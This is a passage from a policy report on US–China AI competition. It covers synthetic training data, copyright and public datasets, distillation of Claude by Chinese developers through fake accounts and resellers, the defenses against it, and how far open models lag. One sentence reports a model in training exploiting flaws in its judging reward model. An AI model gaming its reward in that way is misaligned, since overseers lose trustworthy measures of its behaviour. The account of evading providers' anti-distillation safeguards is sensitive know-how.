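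In 2002 China founded SMEE to build lithography machines, and in 2015 it made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal. Both steps came before the main export controls, which suggests the government would have paid for a domestic industry without them. Chinese companies, though, would probably have kept buying from TSMC and ASML, whose products were better. The controls therefore seem to have changed companies' behavior more than the government's aims.

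The H200 episode weakens Huang's argument. When the United States offered chips, Beijing turned most of them away despite a shortage, so American sales would not necessarily keep China dependent on Nvidia. Because part of China's present shortage is therefore self-imposed, estimates of how much the controls hurt China can be too high.

Both sides can be right, but about different periods. In 2026 the controls on HBM and EUV machines are clearly reducing how much compute China can make. They also prompted extra investment, which has produced an EUV prototype and five DUV machines now in testing, but these will add little compute before the 2030s. A government that expects the most important advances in AI within the next few years has good reason to accept this trade-off, while one that expects the competition to last for decades should worry more about helping to create a rival to ASML.

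## How synthetic data is made and how far it can replace human data

A developer that can't get more chips can still look for better data, and it can start producing synthetic data within days using a model and chips it already has. Developers turned to synthetic data largely because they expected to run short of human-written text.

### How much human text is left

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). They estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, held about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is useless for training, and they expected developers to be able to use 10 to 40 percent of it after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which at best helps about as much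 as having five times as much text.

If a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition makes it worth four times as much, the stock is 510 × 0.2 × 4 = 408 trillion tokens, close to the 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

The text a developer needs depends on its compute. For a training run of *C* calculations, the most efficient number of tokens is roughly

*D* = √(20*C*/6),

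so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. The largest datasets in 2024 had 10 trillion to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens become about 500 trillion after four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected a single training run to use the whole stock in about 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a paper from May 2026, gives a more pessimistic estimate. It puts the available text at about 10 percent of what an efficient training run would need for a next generation of models with 100 times the compute. That figure makes sense only if today's best models already use all the available text. By the 2024 estimate, the web holds about 100 trillion usable tokens even without repetition, so the true share would be several times higher.

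Developers that publish their figures have fallen behind the predicted growth. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion in 2025, and Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, on 17 trillion in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion, but the predicted growth would have reached 86 trillion by 2026. The leading American developers keep their figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are on course to run out of data in 2028.

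Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media platforms could postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. Models can easily produce enough text, but it is harder to produce text that another model can learn from.

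### Rewriting existing text

One way to get more out of human text is to have a model rewrite it. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Engineers select documents that contain a lot of knowledge.
2. A program cuts long documents into sections, because models tend to lose information when they rewrite a long text in one go.
3. A language model rewrites each section in a given style or from a given perspective, with the earlier sections as context.
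4. The program joins the sections and checks that the new version still means the same as the original.

A model trained on a fact only once often fails to learn it. If it is trained on the same sentences many times, it starts to memorize the wording. Training it on differently worded versions repeats the fact without this problem. Moonshot tested the idea by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and then asking it short factual questions.

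| Training text | Passes through it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. For its other large collections of knowledge, Moonshot made at most two new versions of each text, so the number of tokens grew far less than tenfold.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, studied how much rewritten text to use. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted text outside its training data. They tested rewritten web pages as well as "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch on topics suggested by keywords.

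| Training data | Result, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text only | No faster |
| One third rewritten text | Up to 5–10 times faster at larger amounts of data |
| Generated textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One third generated textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds generated textbooks | Worse |

The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 percent. Larger models benefited less from high shares of synthetic data, so this result may not hold for frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger than those in the experiment.

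*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports a similar speedup for a model with 8 billion weights. With 40 percent synthetic data, the model needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. That is 7.7 times faster, not counting the compute used to rewrite the text.

Both comparisons probably overstate the benefit for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, and DatologyAI, which sells data preparation to other companies, used a dataset with very little filtering. Some of the improvement may come from removing bad text, which leading developers already do. BeyondWeb's advantage over Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia, was 2.7-fold.

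Rewriting doesn't require a very capable model. Kang and colleagues got better results from a rewriting model with 8 billion weights than from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better. DatologyAI found only small gains above 3 billion. A lagging developer can therefore use a small open model.

Developers now generate synthetic data on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token dataset. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web text. If one chip running a small model generates 5,000 tokens a second, 8 trillion tokens would take about 440,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $900,000 at $2 per chip-hour and take about nine days on 2,000 chips.

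### Generating answers and keeping the correct ones

Rewriting can only repeat what the original text contains. To produce new material, a developer can give a model problems, let it write many solutions to each, and keep those a verifier accepts. DeepSeek used this method when it developed its reasoning model R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

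According to the paper's supplement, a program checked mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. To test the model's code, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition websites and had an older model write test cases. It then discarded tests that known correct programs failed and selected the ones that exposed known faulty programs.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Its model writes 16 solutions to each, averaging 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of the solutions are correct.

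| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions generated | 100,000 × 16 | 1.6 million |
| Tokens generated | 1.6 million × 5,000 | 8 billion |
| Solutions kept | 1.6 million × 25% | 400,000 |
| Tokens kept | 400,000 × 5,000 | 2 billion |
| Chip time, at 1,000 tokens a second per chip | 8 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 3,600 | 2,200 hours |
| Cost, at $2 per chip-hour | 2,200 × $2 | $4,400 |

With 100 chips, the developer would have its 2 billion tokens in less than a day. That would take 2,200 chip-hours and cost about $2.20 per million tokens. DeepSeek's actual cost was similar, at about $2.50 per million tokens. It spent 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, on creating its datasets and kept about 627,000 solutions to reasoning problems, which come to roughly 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek didn't publish the share of solutions that passed.

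The price depends on this pass rate. If each generated token costs *c* and a share *p* of solutions passes, each token kept costs *c*/*p*. With a pass rate of 1 percent instead of 25, the same 2 billion tokens would cost about $110,000. This is still cheap for a large developer, but no amount of compute will produce correct solutions to problems the model can't solve.

Hard problems also need a more reliable verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. If 25 percent of a model's solutions are correct, 97 percent of those the verifier accepts will be correct, but if only 1 percent are correct, that share falls to about half.

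The method takes too much compute for pretraining. At the rate in the example, 15 trillion tokens would take almost 17 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pretraining of DeepSeek's base model at about 2.66 million. Developers therefore use checked solutions mainly in post-training, where a few billion tokens make a big difference.

They also need a supply of problems. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model extract mathematical concepts from web pages, combine concepts from different pages into new questions, and write the answers. They trained existing models further on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. A model with 8 billion weights reached 71.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and one with 3 billion reached 60 percent.

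The error rate fell in a predictable way, following

*L* = *B*/(*D*₀ + *D*^β) + *E*,

where *D* is the amount of synthetic data, *D*₀ stands for what the model already knew, and *E* is the error that remains however much data it gets. *B* and β are constants that Qin and colleagues estimated from the results. They used the formula to predict accuracy with much more data.

| Synthetic tokens | Predicted accuracy, 3 billion weights | Predicted accuracy, 8 billion weights |
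|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

They concluded that gains shrink after about 300 billion tokens, but this is nearly 70 times the amount they tested. The formula also predicts that the smaller model eventually overtakes the larger one, which is unlikely and suggests that the formula is unreliable so far beyond the data. Any ceiling near 84 percent would apply only to these small models and this way of making problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on 500 problems from the same set.

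### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it goes along. DeepSeek's method works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
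4. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one scores −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore has to keep supplying harder problems as the model improves.

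DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero entirely in this way, without showing it any worked solutions in post-training. Its accuracy on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The training took 198 hours on 512 chips, a little over eight days. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, the datasets and R1 together used 147,000 chip-hours, at a cost of $294,000. That is less than 6 percent of the chip time used to pretrain the base model, although the totals leave out salaries and smaller experiments.

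R1 needed about 80,000 problems with checkable answers, including mathematics, code, science and logic. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute matter more than large numbers of human-written solutions. Reinforcement learning replaced the worked solutions that people would otherwise have written for post-training, but it did not replace the trillions of tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code, from which the base model had already learned.

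Developers now also build simulated workplaces. An agent might have to change a flight booking in imitation airline software, for example, and a program then checks the result. Moonshot generated such tools, tasks and demonstrations for Kimi K2 because examples of long, multi-step tasks are rare on the web. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, describes a similar effort. SKT greatly increased the share of software engineering and tool-use data in its 8.2-trillion-token dataset, and generated new synthetic data partly with open models stronger than its own. A lagging developer can thus improve its data by using what others have published. Training on the output of a rival's closed model raises separate legal questions.

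### Does generated data make models worse?

If models train on text from earlier models, each generation could inherit the mistakes of the last. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this danger model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the output of the one before. The later models got worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

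When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency correctly writes 10,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a new model trained only on these documents can't learn the fact. Over many generations, most rare facts vanish and the text becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues also pointed to two other sources of error: a model can't represent its training data perfectly, and training doesn't find the best possible model.

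Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the danger comes from throwing the old data away. Developers normally keep the human text and add generated text to it. In the example, the original documents would stay in the training set, so the fact could not disappear.

They proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical model whose error can be calculated exactly. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations, *n*, if each generation's data replace the previous data, but only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² if the data accumulate. That sum never exceeds 1.65.

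| Generations | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same pattern. One weakness of the argument is that the dataset grows with every generation. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train on only part of it, so human text could become an ever smaller share of the training text. The developer can prevent this by fixing the share of human text in advance.

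Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They found that a model could stop improving as its dataset grew even if only 1 percent of the data was synthetic. "Collapse" here refers to this lack of improvement rather than to a steady decline over generations, and their theory relies on highly simplified models.

Kang and colleagues tested the claim on more realistic language models. Rewritten text caused no deterioration when they combined it with web text, but generated textbooks often caused some of the damage the theory predicts. The difference makes sense because a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model learned in training. The experiments covered only one generation of synthetic data, so they don't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

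Models such as Kimi K2 and Trinity Large are better evidence that collapse is avoidable in practice, since their developers used synthetic data in pretraining, along with plenty of human text, without ruining them. Verifiers also help prevent collapse, because they add information from outside the model and remove many of its mistakes before the next model can learn them.

Developers can't avoid generated text entirely. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in its base model's training data, but found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Text collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is therefore especially useful as a record of how people write.

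### Where synthetic data falls short

Synthetic data works best where a computer can easily check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was difficult to tell whether they were correct. Programs can now remove much of that difficulty by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language.

**Facts about the world** are harder to supply with synthetic data. A model can restate what it has read and work out some consequences, but it can't discover yesterday's election result or a new drug's side effects by generating more text. On SimpleQA, which has the same kind of short factual questions that Moonshot used, DeepSeek-R1 answered 30.1 percent correctly, compared with 24.9 percent for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. That gain is small compared with the one in mathematics. Moonshot also lists factual errors as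 an unsolved problem in rewriting text on a large scale. Giving a model a search engine often works better than training it on more synthetic text.

**Tasks without a checkable answer**, such as writing a good speech or giving sound legal advice, need a substitute for the verifier. Developers often train another model to predict which answers people would prefer. When DeepSeek did this for helpfulness, the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the judging model. Its rewards kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. More compute can make this worse, because it gives the model more chances to find those flaws.

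**Military and some other data** are scarce because the events they record are rare or secret. A navy that wants to recognize a new type of submarine needs recordings of its sound. It can simulate them, but if the simulator gets the propeller noise wrong, every simulated recording will repeat the error. The same applies to rare diseases and accidents at nuclear plants. Synthetic data can extend a small set of real measurements, for example by varying the background noise, but somebody has to make those measurements first.

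### From decision to usable data

The table gives rough estimates for a developer that already has a suitable model and a few thousand chips.

| Data | Time to generate | Time from decision to usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Checked solutions to existing problems | Hours to days | Days to a few weeks |
| Trillions of tokens of rewritten text | One to several weeks | One to three months |
| Simulated tasks for agents | Days to weeks, once the simulation exists | Two to six months |
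| Answers in fields without a good verifier | Days to weeks | Unknown, because the developer must first find a way to check them |
| Rare physical measurements | Days to weeks for simulated versions | Often years, if real measurements are missing |

Preparation and testing cause most of the delay. Engineers have to write the instructions for the model, check samples of its output for errors, and train small models to see whether the new data help. These tests need little compute. The experiments by Kang and colleagues took a little over 100,000 chip-hours in total, or about two days on 2,000 chips.

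A developer the size of MiniMax, with about 8,000 chips, could use all of them to rewrite 8 trillion tokens in under three days. Compute would still be its bottleneck, but better data would ease that shortage somewhat, because the model would need fewer tokens to reach the same level of performance. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage less, because harder tasks usually need longer attempts and more of them.

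## What governments can change about training data

Developers can generate synthetic data within days, without waiting for a new law, but governments still affect training data. They decide how far copyright limits what developers may copy, and they hold records that aren't on the open web. They can also help the owners of leading models stop competitors from training on those models' answers.

Governments often take years to introduce new copyright rules and public datasets. They can block competitors' access to data in weeks, but doing so doesn't add to their own supply.

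### Copyright

American developers trained their models on copyrighted text first and are finding out afterwards whether that was legal. ARI counted at least 47 American copyright lawsuits over AI training data, compared with around five in China. Most turn on whether training is "fair use", which American law allows without the owner's permission. Three judges gave different answers in 2025:

- In February, Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool.
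- In June, William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books, including printed ones it had bought and scanned, but had no right to keep a library of pirated copies.
- Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its training harmed the market for their books. He added that in many other cases training without permission would be illegal.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 each. The total equals about two weeks of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a book averages 100,000 words, the 500,000 books held about 67 billion tokens. At the settlement's price, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would cost more than $330 billion, which no developer could pay. Ordinary licenses would cost far less, because this settlement was for piracy.

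The rulings for Anthropic and Meta reduced a legal risk but gave neither company new text. A ruling against a developer could have a faster effect, since a court can order the developer to destroy its copies. Synthetic data would not fully remove this risk, because a developer still has to copy a text before a model can rewrite it.

Since January 2019, Japan's copyright law has let anyone copy works to analyze them, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. This removed most of the legal uncertainty about training on copyrighted works, and the change took effect about ten months after the bill was introduced. Japan still has no developer at the frontier, which suggests that permission to use text does little for a country short of chips and experienced researchers.

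The European Commission proposed copyright exceptions for text and data mining in September 2016, but member states had until June 2021, nearly five years later, to put them into national law. Companies may mine any text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, while research organizations may ignore opt-outs. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The supply of text available to companies can therefore shrink as more owners opt out, even if the law doesn't change.

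China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. ARI argues that lawsuits constrain Chinese developers less, because the Communist Party can put its interests ahead of the law. It also argues that access is unequal, because many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number linked to an official identity, while American sites that restrict automated copying usually do so for everyone. American platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, however, collect data from users in nearly every country.

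### Public datasets

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave agencies many tasks concerning scientific data, as the first section described, but no deadlines. Such work can take years. According to AGORA's copy, the plan told the White House budget office to issue regulations that a 2018 law had already required on access to federal data. Much of the data would stay inside secure computing environments, where approved researchers could train or test models without removing the records. That helps medical researchers more than companies that want more text for pretraining.

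The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, had firmer deadlines. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. The department had 120 days to identify the first datasets and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. This schedule is quick for a government, partly because the laboratories already had much of the data.

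China's National Data Administration opened in October 2023, and in May 2024 the government named seven cities as bases for data labeling, in which people add descriptions or correct answers to raw data. By mid-2025, officials said the bases had built more than 500 datasets totaling about 29 petabytes. Since 15 trillion tokens of text take up only about 0.06 petabytes, most of this data must be images, video, scans or other bulky material. The total is a poor guide to how much the data improved any model.

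The European Health Data Space shows how slow a careful program can be. The European Commission proposed it in May 2022 and it became law in March 2025, but researchers and companies must wait until March 2029 to apply to use most types of health record. Such a program can still be worthwhile, because real records of rare diseases will probably be scarce even in 2029 and a model can't generate them.

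| Measure | From proposal or announcement to legal effect | From legal effect to first added data |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's copyright exception | 10 months | None, for text developers could already reach |
| EU text-mining exceptions | Up to 4 years and 9 months | None, unless the owner opts out |
| US AI Action Plan, scientific data | Same day | No date set |
| Genesis Mission | Same day | 9 months, as the target for a first demonstration |
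| China's labeling bases | Same day | About a year or less |
| European Health Data Space | 2 years and 10 months | 4 years |

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". It collects the teacher's answers to many tasks, removes the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

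DeepSeek showed in 2025 how well the technique can work. It trained one copy of an open 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 47 percent. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model, and that copy scored 72.6 percent, close to R1's 79.8 percent. Training on R1's answers improved the small model more than training on its own attempts, though it could already do a lot of mathematics before either kind of training.

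Distillation is also cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax generated over 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic did not publish their length, so the table assumes 5,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens collected (13 million × 5,000) | 65 billion |
| Cost of the answers | $1.6 million |
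| Time to train a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, on 5,000 chips | About 3 hours |

The answers would cost about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Long prompts would raise the cost, but unofficial resellers charge much less than the list price. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Collecting 13 million at that rate would take less than five days.

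A lagging developer could generate the same number of tokens with its own model for far less, about $0.55 per million in the previous section's example. Paying 45 times as much for a teacher model's tokens is worthwhile only on tasks the developer's own model rarely solves. If its own model succeeds 1 percent of the time, a million tokens of correct answers costs $55. A teacher that succeeds half the time provides them for $50. The teacher is most valuable on problems the developer's own model never solves.

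Distillation transfers behavior that the teacher model's answers demonstrate, such as how to plan a long programming task or use a tool. Anthropic reports that gains in reasoning also carry over to subjects that barely appear in the exchanges. But the student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its safeguards against misuse or the research that will lead to the next model. To overtake the teacher, a developer needs to run its own experiments and reinforcement learning.

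Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The estimate above suggests that the fine-tuning itself needs few of them. Chip controls have more effect before fine-tuning, when the developer pretrains a capable student model, and afterward, when the developer tries to improve on what the student learned.

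### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, Just Security reports. Google cited a case with 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, published the most detailed figures. It said Chinese developers had reached Claude through resellers and networks of fake accounts, and that the campaigns it disclosed in February involved about 24,000 fake accounts.

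| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

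These counts may overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. It says both companies collected these exchanges for training and that Moonshot saved at least some of them, but does not give either company's share. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic can see requests to its own models but not what a competitor's training run gained from them, and it has a commercial interest in limiting these competitors.

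On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supported the allegations in a joint advisory. They named every developer in the table except Xiaomi, and added StepFun. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, as quoted in Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented no direct evidence that the government directed them.

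Model release dates weaken the agencies' argument about DeepSeek's costs. The agencies called the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But most of the models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Those models could have supplied training data for later updates but not for the original versions. Older GPT-4 models could have supplied data for both. DeepSeek denies having deliberately pretrained V3 on synthetic data.

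China's embassy in Washington said in April that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S.", according to Newsday. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a technique widely accepted in the industry. CyberScoop reports that the American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media companies for training on their work without permission.

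That comparison is partly fair, but fake accounts and secretly forwarded customer data go well beyond ordinary distillation. Copyright law gives American developers little help, because text that a model writes by itself has no human author and so generally has no copyright in the United States. They therefore have to base their complaint mainly on fraud and broken terms of use.

### The American government's response

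Officials reacted within two months of the February disclosures, but mostly with warnings. Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In an April 23 memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with developers and explore penalties. According to The Next Web, the memo was a policy statement, not a binding regulation.

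The main penalty under discussion is the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying certain technology to listed firms without a license. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had still listed no one over distillation.

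Huizenga's bill would not produce quick penalties either. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would allow financial sanctions but not require them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to drop a penalty if a company stops. Other bills would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the military. Chinese developers would lose customers but could still collect answers.

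The government could clarify antitrust law faster. If several developers shared information about suspicious accounts, they could spot networks of accounts that no single company can see. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that developers were sharing little because they did not know what antitrust rules allowed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar question about cybersecurity with a joint policy statement in 2014. They could do the same for distillation without waiting for Congress.

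### How well does blocking work?

Developers can improve their own defenses without government action. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The company makes Claude's full reasoning harder to obtain, blocks suspicious requests and limits accounts that keep trying. It shut some accounts within two hours of an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese report on the announcement.

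Hiding the reasoning makes the remaining data less useful. 许 reports a test in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. A distiller can therefore still build a capable programming model without the full reasoning.

Blocking also has drawbacks for the leader. Anthropic says it turned away paying customers who would have used trillions of tokens. It estimates a false alarm rate of under 0.1 percent, so up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could still fail. The three agencies also advised developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld warns that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

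There is some evidence that defenses against distillation delay competitors. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said improved safeguards were partly responsible for holding it up. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, about a month late, but new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to push the release into 2027. This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

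The objection that distillation is too leaky to stop is partly right. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NPR (2026) that finding it among legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Distillers have several ways around one company's defenses:

- **Other providers.** Z.ai gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.
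- **Resold transcripts.** SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic alleges.
- **Data already collected.** A new defense doesn't remove answers that a developer has stored.
- **Open-weight models.** A developer can generate answers from one on its own chips, with no account for an American company to close.

Even a large reduction in exchanges may leave enough data for distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 percent, about 15 million would remain, more than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

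Open-weight models limit the lead that blocking can protect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Developers can get answers of that quality from GLM-5.2, so blocking their access to American models mainly denies them roughly the latest six months of progress. But if Z.ai and Moonshot depend on American answers as heavily as the agencies claim, effective blocking would also slow later open models, and everyone who learns from those models would fall further behind.

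Blocking distillation is therefore the fastest data measure available to a leading developer, and it works best when all the leaders do it together. On present evidence, it delays competitors by months at most. Losing compute would probably hurt them more. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the usual six months between its major releases could grow to a year or longer if it lost access to chips abroad.

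## How quickly a lagging actor could catch up

Losing six months matters much more to a developer three months behind the frontier than to one years behind. Chinese developers can seem to be in either position. Their best models match what American companies released a few months earlier, but Huawei produces only about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. How soon they could catch up depends on which of these gaps they have to close.

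### Months behind

To measure a gap in months, analysts take a follower's best model and find when the leaders first had one as good. Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

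A lag measured this way depends on when models are released. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when they were released.

Averaging over many releases gives a steadier figure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier measurement was three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete.

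Other tests show larger gaps:

- The US government's evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, but it still trails by six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

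Public test questions can end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag measured on secret tests is probably more accurate.

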